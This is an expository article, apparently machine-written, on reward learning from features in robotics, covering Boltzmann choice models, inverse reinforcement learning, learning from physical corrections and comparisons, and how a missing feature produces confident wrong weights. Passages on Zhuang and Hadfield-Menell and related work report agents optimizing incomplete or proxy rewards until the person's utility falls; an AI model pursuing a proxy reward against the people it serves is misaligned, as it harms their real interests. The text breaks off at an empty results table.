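# Detecting and repairing missing features in feature-based reward learning

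## Rewards built from features, and how their weights are inferred

In reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a machine infers from people's behaviour what they want it to do. It learns a reward function, a rule that gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. A robot can then plan by searching for the behaviour that scores highest. A reward carries over to new situations, whereas a copied motion fits only the situation in which someone demonstrated it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm closer to one table. A robot that learns a reward from the push will also move closer to the next table.

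Much of this work builds the reward out of features, which are measurable properties of what the robot does. In the standard setup, a designer supplies the list of features and the robot learns only how much each one counts. This makes learning fast, but the robot can learn only preferences that those features can express.

### The coffee cup and the linear reward

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table. A laptop lies on the way and a person sits nearby. Versions of this scene run through the literature, from the earliest experiments with pushed robot arms to Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the arm three features. They write them as costs, which a robot minimises.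 With the signs flipped, so that more is better, the features are:

- efficiency, Φ_E(τ) = −Σ ‖(x_t − x_{t−1})/Δt‖², which is minus the sum of squared speeds;
- closeness to the table, Φ_T(τ) = −Σ ‖x_t − x_table‖;
- clearance from the laptop, Φ_L(τ) = −Σ max(0, L − ‖x_t − x_laptop‖), which is zero as long as the cup stays at least a distance L away and falls as it comes closer.

Here τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states x_0, x_1, … that the arm passes through, and Δt is the time between two states. A lower-case φ stands for the value of a feature in one state and a capital Φ for its sum over the trajectory. The reward is a weighted sum:

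R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ_E Φ_E(τ) + θ_T Φ_T(τ) + θ_L Φ_L(τ)

The numbers θ are the weights. The three features are the feature set, and all the rewards the robot can form by weighting them make up its hypothesis space.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the arm has only two ways to go.

| Trajectory | Efficiency | Closeness to table | Clearance from laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | −2 | −3 | −4 |
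| Detour around it | −3 | −3 | −1 |

With θ = (1, 0, 0), only efficiency counts. The straight path scores −2 and the detour scores −3, so the robot goes over the laptop. With θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6), the straight path scores −4 and the detour scores −3, so the robot takes the detour.

### The Boltzmann model of human choice

To get from behaviour back to weights, the robot needs a model of how a person with weights θ would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour is too strict, because people are clumsy, especially when they steer an arm with seven joints. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, under which people pick better options more often, but not always:

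P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have chosen. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the highest-reward trajectory approaches 1. In the example with θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6), the detour earns one more point of reward, so a person with those weights takes it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

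Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the exponential form. If a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, and nothing else is assumed about them, the maximum-entropy distribution over their choices is the Boltzmann distribution. A wider margin means a lower β.

Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so doubling θ and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. For example, θ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) with β = 1 and θ = (1.6, 0, 1.2) with β = 0.5 describe the same person. A value of β therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the length of θ. Bobu and colleagues infer β from the input instead of setting it by hand, so they need to fix the length of θ, which they set to one. Others fix β at 1 and let the length of θ vary, which is harmless unless someone wants to compare β between weightings.

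The same model covers several kinds of human input. Jeon and colleagues show that these differ in the set of options the person chooses from and in how each option translates into a robot trajectory. A person giving a demonstration chooses among all possible trajectories, a person correcting a moving robot chooses among pushes, and a person answering a comparison question chooses between two trajectories. For demonstrations and corrections, the researcher has to guess the set of options because nobody presents them to the person, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

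### Weights from demonstrations

Inferring a reward from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. The problem has no unique answer. If all the weights are zero, for instance, every trajectory is optimal, and so is whatever the person showed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by asking for a distribution over trajectories whose average features equal those of the demonstrations and which has no other preferences. That distribution is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Fitting it means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gradient has a simple form:

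gradient = average Φ of the demonstrations − average Φ expected under the current θ

The robot starts with some weights, computes how a person with those weights would behave on average, and compares that with the demonstrations. If the demonstrations keep more clearance from the laptop than expected, the robot raises the laptop weight. It repeats this until the expected and demonstrated averages match.

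In the two-path example, suppose the robot starts from θ = (1, 0, 0) and the person demonstrates the detour. The model gives the detour a probability of 27%, the expected features are about (−2.27, −3, −3.19), and the gradient is about (−0.73, 0, 2.19). The laptop weight rises and the efficiency weight falls. The table weight does not change because both paths are equally close to the table, so the demonstration provides no information about that weight.

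Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces of 25 drivers over 12 weeks and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They trained a linear reward over these counts on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the remaining routes from origin and destination alone. The predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of its distance, a modest gain over the 72% for a baseline that picked the fastest route.

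A single best θ hides how uncertain the answer is. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that there is usually too little information to settle on one reward, and that the robot should keep a probability for each. It begins with a prior P(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) P(θ)

Suppose the robot considers only the two weightings from the example, starts with even odds and sets β = 1. One demonstrated detour raises the probability of (0.8, 0, 0.6) from 50% to 73%, and three independent detours raise it to 95%.

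Ramachandran and Amir applied the Boltzmann form to single actions, scoring each by the best total reward still obtainable after it. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this gives odd results when paths branch. In their example, three routes have equal reward, but two of them share a first step. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas a model over whole trajectories gives each route one third. Later work on robot arms mostly scores whole trajectories.

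The denominator is hard to compute because an arm can follow infinitely many trajectories. Bobu and colleagues instead used a sample of 1,500 trajectories, which they produced by drawing random weightings and planning the best trajectory for each. They say this sampling works well in practice but that they have no theoretical justification for it.

### Weights from corrections

People give demonstrations before the robot acts, but they can also correct it during the task, for example by pushing its arm down when it carries a cup too high above the table. Conventional controllers treat such a push as a disturbance. The arm yields but returns to its old path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the robot treat the push as evidence about θ and use it to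 replan the rest of the task.

A push acts at one moment, whereas the reward scores whole trajectories. So the robot first turns the push into a trajectory that the person might have wanted. It takes its planned trajectory and bends it in the direction of the force:

τ_corrected = τ_planned + μ A⁻¹ u

Here u contains the push at the moment of contact and zeros at all other times, and μ sets the size of the bend. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the push bends the path smoothly instead of moving a single point.

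The next step is to assume that the person wants a high reward but also wants to spend little effort. Under the Boltzmann model, with β fixed at 1, the probability of the corrected trajectory is then proportional to exp(θ·Φ(corrected) − λ‖τ_corrected − τ_planned‖²), where λ is the price of effort. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the denominator by a bell curve around the planned trajectory, and they add a prior that keeps the new weights θ′ close to the current weights θ. What remains is to find the θ′ that maximises

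θ′·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ′ = θ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

A feature's weight goes up if the push raised the feature and down if the push lowered it, and the constant α sets the size of the step. In the example, a robot with θ = (1, 0, 0) plans to go straight over the laptop, and the person pushes it onto the detour. The push changes the features by (−1, 0, 3). With α = 0.2, the new weights are (0.8, 0, 0.6), so after this one push the robot prefers the detour. The rule applies the full update to every push, whatever the person meant by it.

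Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on a real seven-joint arm with ten participants, all with technical backgrounds. In three tasks, participants had to correct the arm, which started out tilting the cup, carrying it too high or passing over the laptop. Correcting the learning robot took significantly less force and contact time than correcting a controller that yielded and then returned to its old path, and the learning robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the robot had understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for the controller that did not learn, but they did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

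These are strong results for a small study, but the conditions favored the method. The experimenters chose the objective and showed it to the participants, and the robot had exactly two features in each task: velocity and the one that needed fixing. The paper states this openly: "we assume the relevant set of features for each task are given".

### Weights from comparisons

People find it hard to steer a many-jointed arm well, and harder still to put a number on how good a motion was. Saying which of two motions they prefer is easier. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, learn a linear reward from such answers alone. With two options the Boltzmann model reduces to a logistic curve:

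P(person prefers τ_1 to τ_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·(Φ(τ_1) − Φ(τ_2))))

Biyik and colleagues leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1, and limit the length of θ to at most one. After each answer, or batch of answers, the robot updates its distribution over θ by Bayes' rule. If people never erred, each answer would rule out every weighting on one side of a plane through the space of weights. One answer carries little information, so Biyik and colleagues select the pairs of trajectories whose answers should reduce the uncertainty about θ the most. The formula uses only the difference in features, so comparing two trajectories that are equally close to the table gives no information about the table weight.

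### Short feature lists and the assumption behind them

The feature list is kept short mainly because data is scarce. A person at home will give a robot only a handful of demonstrations or pushes. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that robots learning during deployment have to search a low-dimensional space of rewards, because the data available cannot support learning from raw observations. The main alternative, deep inverse reinforcement learning, trains a neural network on raw states instead of using a feature list, but needs much more data.

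Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in the feature averages taken from demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a longer list adds little error. But a longer list can make the weights harder to determine. If two features rise and fall together in every demonstration, they can share the credit in any proportion, and such coincidences become more likely as features are added.

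Short feature lists also give weights that people can interpret. Ziebart and colleagues converted their weights into seconds of driving and found, for example, that each extra road segment was equivalent to 1.4 more seconds of driving, a small penalty on routes made up of many short roads. A designer can judge whether such a figure is sensible.

A designer cannot be certain that a list of features is complete. The maker of a household robot does not know what the buyer owns or how the buyer wants it treated, and Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between people and can change from day to day. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that representing every possible reward would take an infinite collection of basis functions, of which a feature list keeps only a finite number. Combining the listed features in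 new ways does not supply the missing ones. Language models can now propose features from a description of the task, which makes the list much easier to write, but Merker and colleagues and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both still take the set of candidate features as given.

All the methods above therefore assume that the person's reward lies somewhere in the hypothesis space. Ziebart and colleagues can guarantee that a robot that matches the demonstrated features does as well as the demonstrator only if the demonstrator's reward is linear in those features. Suppose the person beside the table mostly wants hot coffee kept away from their body. No choice of θ_E, θ_T and θ_L expresses that wish. A Bayesian robot has the same problem, even though it tracks its uncertainty. Its probabilities sum to one over the weightings it can represent, so they measure which of those weightings is most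 likely, but not whether any of them is right.

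## How a missing feature produces confident wrong weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between any two weightings by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what the person did:

P(θ₁ | input) / P(θ₂ | input) = [P(input | θ₁) / P(input | θ₂)] × [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)]

How far an input shifts the odds between two weightings depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. If θ₁ gives the input a probability of one in a million and θ₂ one in a billion, the odds shift toward θ₁ by a factor of a thousand, just as they would if the probabilities were 50% and 0.05%. A weighting can therefore become the most probable while explaining the input badly, as long as the others explain it worse, and more input of the same kind raises its odds further.

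### Where the posterior settles

How fast the lead grows depends on how far each weighting's predictions are from the truth. Let P₀(y) be the true frequency with which the person gives input y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance between these frequencies and the predictions of a weighting θ:

D(θ) = Σ P₀(y) ln( P₀(y) / P(y | θ) )

The divergence D(θ) is zero if the predictions match the frequencies exactly and positive otherwise. After n independent inputs, the log odds of θ₁ over θ₂ have changed by about n(D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)). The odds grow exponentially in favor of the weighting with the smaller divergence, so the posterior concentrates around the weighting with the smallest divergence. If the hypothesis space doesn't contain the true reward, the posterior narrows around the closest approximation in the same way that it would have narrowed around the true reward.

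Robert Berk proved a version of this result in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves it for a much wider class of models and works out how fast the posterior narrows. The theorem assumes independent inputs from one fixed distribution, a prior with enough probability near the closest point, and a hypothesis space that is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself. For a robot with a handful of weights, independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A person who corrects a moving robot reacts to what it learned from the last correction, so each input depends on the ones before.

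The closest approximation is sometimes good enough. For instance, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise can still recover the right curve. A missing feature tends to do more harm, because it can shift the best-fitting weights of the features that remain.

### A worked example with one known feature

Suppose a robot learns from comparisons and knows a single feature, x. The person cares only about a missing feature, z, and picks the option with more z 95% of the time. In 80% of the comparisons, the option with more x also has more z. The option with more x then wins with probability

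0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Suppose the two options always differ by 1 in x. With a weight of θ on x, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the higher-x option wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The weight that yields 77% is ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21, and the fitted weight tends to this value as comparisons accumulate, even though the true weight of x is 0.

The standard error is 1/√(n × 0.77 × 0.23), which is about 0.24 after 100 comparisons and 0.075 after 1,000. The true value is then 5 standard errors from the estimate after 100 comparisons and 16 after 1,000. The posterior is just as narrow. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves that when the logarithm of the likelihood is concave in the weight, as it is here, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

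If the robot considers only the weights 0 and 1.21 and starts with even odds, 100 comparisons typically bring the odds to about five million to one in favor of 1.21. The correct weight for x is 0, but in a model without z, that weight implies that the person chooses at random, which the choices clearly contradict.

The fit doesn't reveal the missing feature either. With a weight of 1.21, the model predicts exactly how often the higher-x option wins, so the divergence is zero even though the robot is wrong about why that option wins. If the differences in x varied in size, a single weight might fail to match all the frequencies, and a check of the fit could reveal the mismatch. But the width of the posterior would then also be unreliable. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) notes that under misspecification the posterior variance no longer matches the smallest variance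 that an unbiased estimator could achieve.

The harm appears when the correlation changes. Suppose that in deployment the option with more x has less z in 80% of cases. A robot that chooses the option with more x now chooses the worse option 80% of the time. It still predicts that the person will agree with 77% of its choices, but the person would agree with 23%.

### The same error in regression

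Statisticians know this problem from regression as omitted-variable bias. Suppose that y = b_x x + b_z z + noise, and an analyst regresses y on x alone. The estimated slope tends to

b_x + b_z d

where d is the slope from a regression of z on x. More data reduces the noise but leaves the term b_z d unchanged.

The formula reproduces the example. Let x and z each equal 1 if the first option has more of the corresponding feature and −1 if it has less, and let y equal 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise. Then b_x = 0, b_z = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slope on x tends to 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which equals the 77% of wins minus the 23% of losses.

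In a linear regression the bias vanishes if x and z are uncorrelated, but in the Boltzmann model some bias remains. Suppose x and z are unrelated, and the person has a weight of 1 on x and 2.94 on z, the weight that by itself yields the 95%. The higher-x option then wins only 55% of the time, and the fitted weight on x is 0.21 instead of 1. The sign is right, but the weight shrinks because the robot has to treat every choice the person made for the sake of z as noise.

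### Absorbed credit, swinging weights and a flat posterior

How a missing feature affects the weights depends on how the known features change while the person acts on the missing one, and on whether the robot can revise β.

If a known feature changes the same way in most inputs, as x does above, the learner credits it instead of the missing feature. In a physical example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance to people. The push also changes the arm's distance to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. Demonstrations can have the same effect, for example when paths that avoid the person's body happen to avoid the laptop too.

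The weight of a known feature oscillates when some inputs raise the feature and others lower it. Under the correction rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, a push meant to correct something else still changes the table weight whenever it happens to move the arm up or down. If successive pushes alternately raise and lower the table feature by 1, and the step size α is 0.2, the weight moves up and down by 0.2 and never settles because α does not shrink. The person may then have to correct these unwanted changes too, and those corrections cause more of them. Bobu and colleagues observed such oscillations when people corrected the tilt of a cup and the robot had only the table feature.

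Keeping a full posterior does not prevent swings if β is fixed. Suppose x has nothing to do with the person's choices, so that the higher-x option wins half the time, and the robot considers only the weights 1.1 and −1.1. Under these weights, that option would win 75% and 25% of the time, respectively, so both are equally far from the truth. Each win multiplies the odds in favor of 1.1 by three, and each loss divides them by three. If the odds start even, a surplus of ten wins or ten losses, which is not unusual after 100 comparisons, produces odds of 59,000 to one for one of the weights, though later comparisons can reverse them.

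The posterior stays flat if no known feature accounts for the input and the robot can lower β. At β = 0 the weights no longer affect the predictions, so the input carries no information about θ and the robot keeps its prior. In the case just described, both weights predict 50% once β falls to zero, which is correct. This is the least harmful outcome, and methods that infer β are designed to produce it.

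Inferring β does not protect against absorbed credit. If the robot fixes the length of θ at one in the 77% example, it infers a weight of 1 on x and β = 1.21. It would infer the same values for a person who really cares about x and follows it 77% of the time.

### How much reward a missing feature can cost

A wrong weight matters only if it leads to worse behavior. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, derive an upper limit on the loss. They assume that the true reward is linear, R = θ*·φ, with θ* of length one. The robot sees only Aφ, where the matrix A may drop some features or blend several into one. It watches a teacher and finds behavior whose expected feature totals match the teacher's as far as it can see. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

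ρ(A; θ*) = max θ*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The vectors v with Av = 0 are the changes in the features that the robot cannot see. The teaching risk is therefore the largest change in reward, per unit change in the features, that the robot cannot see. If A drops some features, ρ is the length of the vector of dropped weights. For a person with θ* = (0.8, 0, 0.6), a robot that lacks the laptop feature has ρ = 0.6.

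If the robot matches the visible totals to within ε, its true reward differs from the teacher's by less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; θ*) × diameter

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any change at right angles to the invisible ones. The diameter is the largest distance between the expected feature totals of any two behaviors. In the cup example, a third path could be as slow as the detour but still pass over the laptop. Its features would be (−3, −3, −4), compared with (−3, −3, −1) for the detour. Without the laptop feature, the robot cannot tell the two paths apart. Their true rewards differ by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, the largest gap possible between two such paths that lie 3 apart when the teaching risk is 0.6.

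Perfect demonstrations do not remove the risk and can even be a poor choice. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row, with rewards that rise from negative at the left end to positive at the right. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. If the teacher heads for the right end and stays there, the learner can match the teacher on everything it can see by heading for the left end. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbor collects less reward, but the worst the learner can then do is move back and forth on the other side of the middle.

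Haug and colleagues also prove, under a smoothness condition, that if ρ is above zero, the truly best behavior is suboptimal under every reward the robot can represent. So a perfect demonstration looks imperfect no matter how the robot weights its features, which is a clue that something is missing. But if ρ is small, some weighting makes the demonstration look nearly optimal, and ordinary human error could easily hide the shortfall.

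In simulated grids with 100 features, learners' results varied less as the teaching risk ρ fell, but many learners with a high risk still did well, so the bound is pessimistic. The robot cannot compute ρ, because ρ depends on the true weights and on the features the robot lacks. ρ is more useful to a teacher who knows both. In the simulations, teachers who added whichever feature lowered ρ the most did consistently better than teachers who added features at random.

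The limit on the loss depends on how far the features can vary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the case where they can vary a great deal. They describe the world by L attributes, each of which raises the person's utility as it increases. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a constraint function that also rises with each attribute must stay at or below zero. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot maximizes it subject to the constraint.

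Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an ignored attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that counts toward its score, and score higher.

The second theorem gives the condition under which a minimum is harmful: for every level of utility u, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete reward eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough; without the condition, this is not guaranteed. Diminishing returns to every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

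Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but rewards only two of them. The designer's utility rises at first and later drops below its starting level, whichever two are rewarded.

For a robot arm, the first theorem is more relevant than the second. Clearance from the person's body often competes with efficiency, so a robot that scores only efficiency will give up clearance wherever that shortens the path. But the loss is bounded, because an arm has a limited reach and a cup holds a limited amount of coffee. The model also understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that the reward counts only things the person values, whereas the robot in the 77% example pursues a feature the person does not value at all.

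Such a feature may have received its weight because it is a means to what the person wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how harmful this can be. In its main example, an instrumental state has a true reward of −1 and a terminal state has a large reward, but after reaching the terminal state the agent must wait a very long time before it can collect that reward again. If the learned reward gives the instrumental state even a twentieth of the terminal state's value, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying in the instrumental state, where its true reward is −1 at every step.

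Within their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two ways for a robot to increase utility despite an incomplete reward. The first is to hold every attribute the reward omits at its current level, so that any gain in the reward is a gain in utility. This is hard in practice because the robot has no features for the attributes it must hold constant. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

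### Whether a richer model removes the problem

One possible fix is to give the robot a longer feature list, or a neural network that can represent almost any reward. This works in the 77% example. The features x and z disagree in about 20 of 100 comparisons, and the person follows z in about 19 of those. If the list includes both features, the fitted weights tend to 2.94 on z and 0 on x.

This depends on the 20 disagreements. Without them, any split of the weight between x and z would fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help. Longer feature lists make such overlaps more likely, so adding features often replaces a missing feature with an undetermined weight. That is still an improvement, because the posterior over that weight stays wide and a well-chosen question can determine it.

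A neural network also cannot recover information that no sensor records. If the person cares how hot the coffee is and the robot cannot measure temperature, a larger network will at best find a proxy for temperature. Haug and colleagues count installing a new sensor as one way of teaching a feature.

Even a complete list does not guarantee a good outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only rewards that leave attributes out. It studies rewards that rise with every attribute the person values but trade them off at the wrong rates, and it assumes that the attributes can vary only within limits. If utility is η or less at some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, then some reward of this kind drives utility to η or below. For example,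 a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction may end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are not satisfied at all.

Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a continuous, bounded world, a learned reward can match the true one to within any tolerance on almost all sampled states and still be highest at the worst state. A neural network could in principle represent a narrow spike at that state, but a weighted sum of a few smooth features usually could not. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is not a natural function to learn, and both theorems show only that harmful rewards exist, not how often training would produce them. A wrong trade-off is also easier to repair than a missing feature, since a robot with all the features can still learn the right trade-offs from more input.

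Adding features also does not correct errors in the model of human choice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes what happens when people's behavior does not follow from their reward in the way the robot assumes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the size of the resulting error. These papers complement the work of Haug and colleagues and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because a robot can have every relevant feature and still infer the wrong reward.

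Richer models can also make a missing feature harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain some reward that explains any single input. The robot then mistakes a missing feature for slight noise, and it needs much more input to detect that no reward in the space fits. They add that repeatedly rebuilding the hypothesis space to fit new input risks overfitting to the most recent input. They still support richer models, but they expect any model to miss some of the reasons behind people's input, so a robot with a richer model still needs a way to recognize input it cannot explain.

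## Detecting a missing feature from physical corrections, and limiting what is learned

A robot that infers β together with the weights stays close to its prior when no weighting explains the input. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. For demonstrations, the robot can wait until the person has finished, then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of every combination of θ and β on a grid. But it has to interpret a push while the arm is still moving.

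### Why joint inference is too slow during a task

In the grid for demonstrations, each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1. With three features, this gives 19 distinct weightings after scaling every weight vector θ to length one, and Bobu and colleagues pair each with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Six features would give 665 weightings, and ten would give 58,025. The robot must compute a separate denominator in the Boltzmann model for each pair of θ and β. For demonstrations, it can prepare the sample trajectories for these denominators in advance. But a person who pushes the robot is choosing among ways to bend its current path, which changes with every update, so the robot would need new samples after each push.

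Ideally, the robot would update its weights and replan 60 times a second. Bobu and colleagues devised a shortcut that comes closer to this rate. It first estimates β without using θ, then uses that estimate to set how far θ moves. Replanning still takes longer than a sixtieth of a second, and the robot ignores further pushes until the new plan is ready.

### How efficiently a push changes the features

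The push u is a list of k joint torques (turning forces), one for each joint, so k = 7 for the arm in these experiments. The sum of their squares, ‖u‖², measures the person's effort, and λ is the price of effort in units of reward. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as in the ungated rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, and computes the features of the corrected path. The Boltzmann model then gives

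P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θ·Φ(corrected) − λ‖u‖²))

To get rid of θ, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person decides in two steps. The person chooses the features that the corrected path should have, and then chooses a push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same features earn the same θ·Φ, so this term cancels when the model compares only those pushes:

P(u | Φ(corrected), β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū

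The integral runs over every push ū that would have produced the same features. Bobu and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve around u*, the smallest of those pushes. A larger β makes the curve narrower in each of its k directions, which adds (k/2) ln β to the log-likelihood. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the observed push is

(k/2) ln β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimator

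β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Bobu and colleagues published the same formula without λ in 2018.

Suppose the robot's only feature is closeness to the table. If the person pushes the arm straight down, a much smaller push could not have brought it equally close, so β̂ is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the arm sinks a little, a light downward push would have had the same effect on the feature, so β̂ is low. With k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, β̂ is 3.5 if ‖u*‖² = 9 and 0.39 if ‖u*‖² = 1.

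If a single feature changes in proportion to the push, the smallest push u* is the part of u that points in the direction in which the feature changes fastest, and ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the squared size of the rest, which doesn't change the feature. In the seven-dimensional space of torques, the push with β̂ = 3.5 points 18 degrees away from this direction, and the push with β̂ = 0.39 points 72 degrees away.

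β̂ also depends on how hard the person pushes. Doubling the force of the well-aimed push quadruples the wasted part, so β̂ falls from 3.5 to 0.88. Halving the force of the badly aimed push raises its β̂ from 0.39 to 1.56. A gentle push meant for something else can therefore score higher than a firm push at a feature the robot knows.

### Multiplying the update by the probability that the push was explained

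Changing λ rescales every β̂, so no fixed value counts as low. Bobu and colleagues therefore learn from examples what to expect. They introduce a hidden variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features explain the push and 0 if they do not. They collect pushes for which they know E, compute β̂ for each, and fit a chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to each group. They do this separately for every feature. When a new push arrives, the robot starts with even odds on E and applies Bayes' rule:

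P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1) / (P(β̂ | E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0))

The robot then changes the weights by

θ′ = θ + α g (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

where the gate g is the probability that the push was explained, given both β̂ and the change in the features. With a step size α of 0.5 and a feature change of 0.4, the weight moves by 0.18 if g is 0.9 and by 0.02 if g is 0.1. At g = 1 the weight moves by the full 0.2, and the rule is the ungated update. That update is thus the special case in which the robot is certain that its features explain every push. At g = 0 the robot keeps its old weights.

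β̂ does not determine the gate alone, because the model also predicts how the features should change in each case. If E = 1, the person favors changes ΔΦ = Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned) that raise the reward. If E = 0, the changes are random noise around the planned path, and a constant ν sets how tightly they cluster. This gives

g = a₁ / (a₁ + a₀), with a₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(θ′·ΔΦ) and a₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) c exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

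Here c is the constant that makes the noise distribution sum to one. The new weights θ′ appear on both sides of the update, so the robot has to solve for them numerically.

A large change in a known feature opens the gate, because the noise model gives large changes low probability. Suppose β̂ leaves the odds on E even and ν = π, so c = 1, and the reward term is small enough to ignore. A feature change of 0.4 then gives a gate of 0.62, and a change of 1 gives 0.96. So a push unrelated to the known features can still pass the gate if it happens to move one of them a long way.

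When a person twists a tilted cup upright and the robot's only feature is closeness to the table, the ungated rule makes the table weight swing. The gated rule barely changes the weight because β̂ is low immediately, and the path stays smooth. When the person instead pushes the arm down because the cup is too high, β̂ rises and both rules bring the table weight close to its true value of 1.

### Tests with recorded pushes and with a learning robot

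Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β̂ separates explained pushes from unexplained ones. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup and did not learn from their corrections. The researchers told them which feature to correct: the distance to the table, the distance to the person or the angle of the cup. Afterwards, they computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of these features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

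β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes mostly scored close to zero, while explained ones scored higher on average and varied more. The difference is real but modest: an F of that size with 521 residual degrees of freedom accounts for about 2% of the variation in β̂, so a single push often leaves real doubt about E. The recordings also confirmed that the gate has something to prevent, because unexplained pushes changed the known features by amounts that were far from negligible.

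Twelve other people then taught a robot as it learned with the ungated rule and with the gated rule. They did not know how either rule worked. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that the person needed to correct in only one task of each pair. In the tasks with a missing feature, participants were also asked to undo any unwanted changes the robot made. The experimenters showed everyone the desired path beforehand, so they could measure regret as the difference in features between that path and the one the robot took.

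| | Feature known | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
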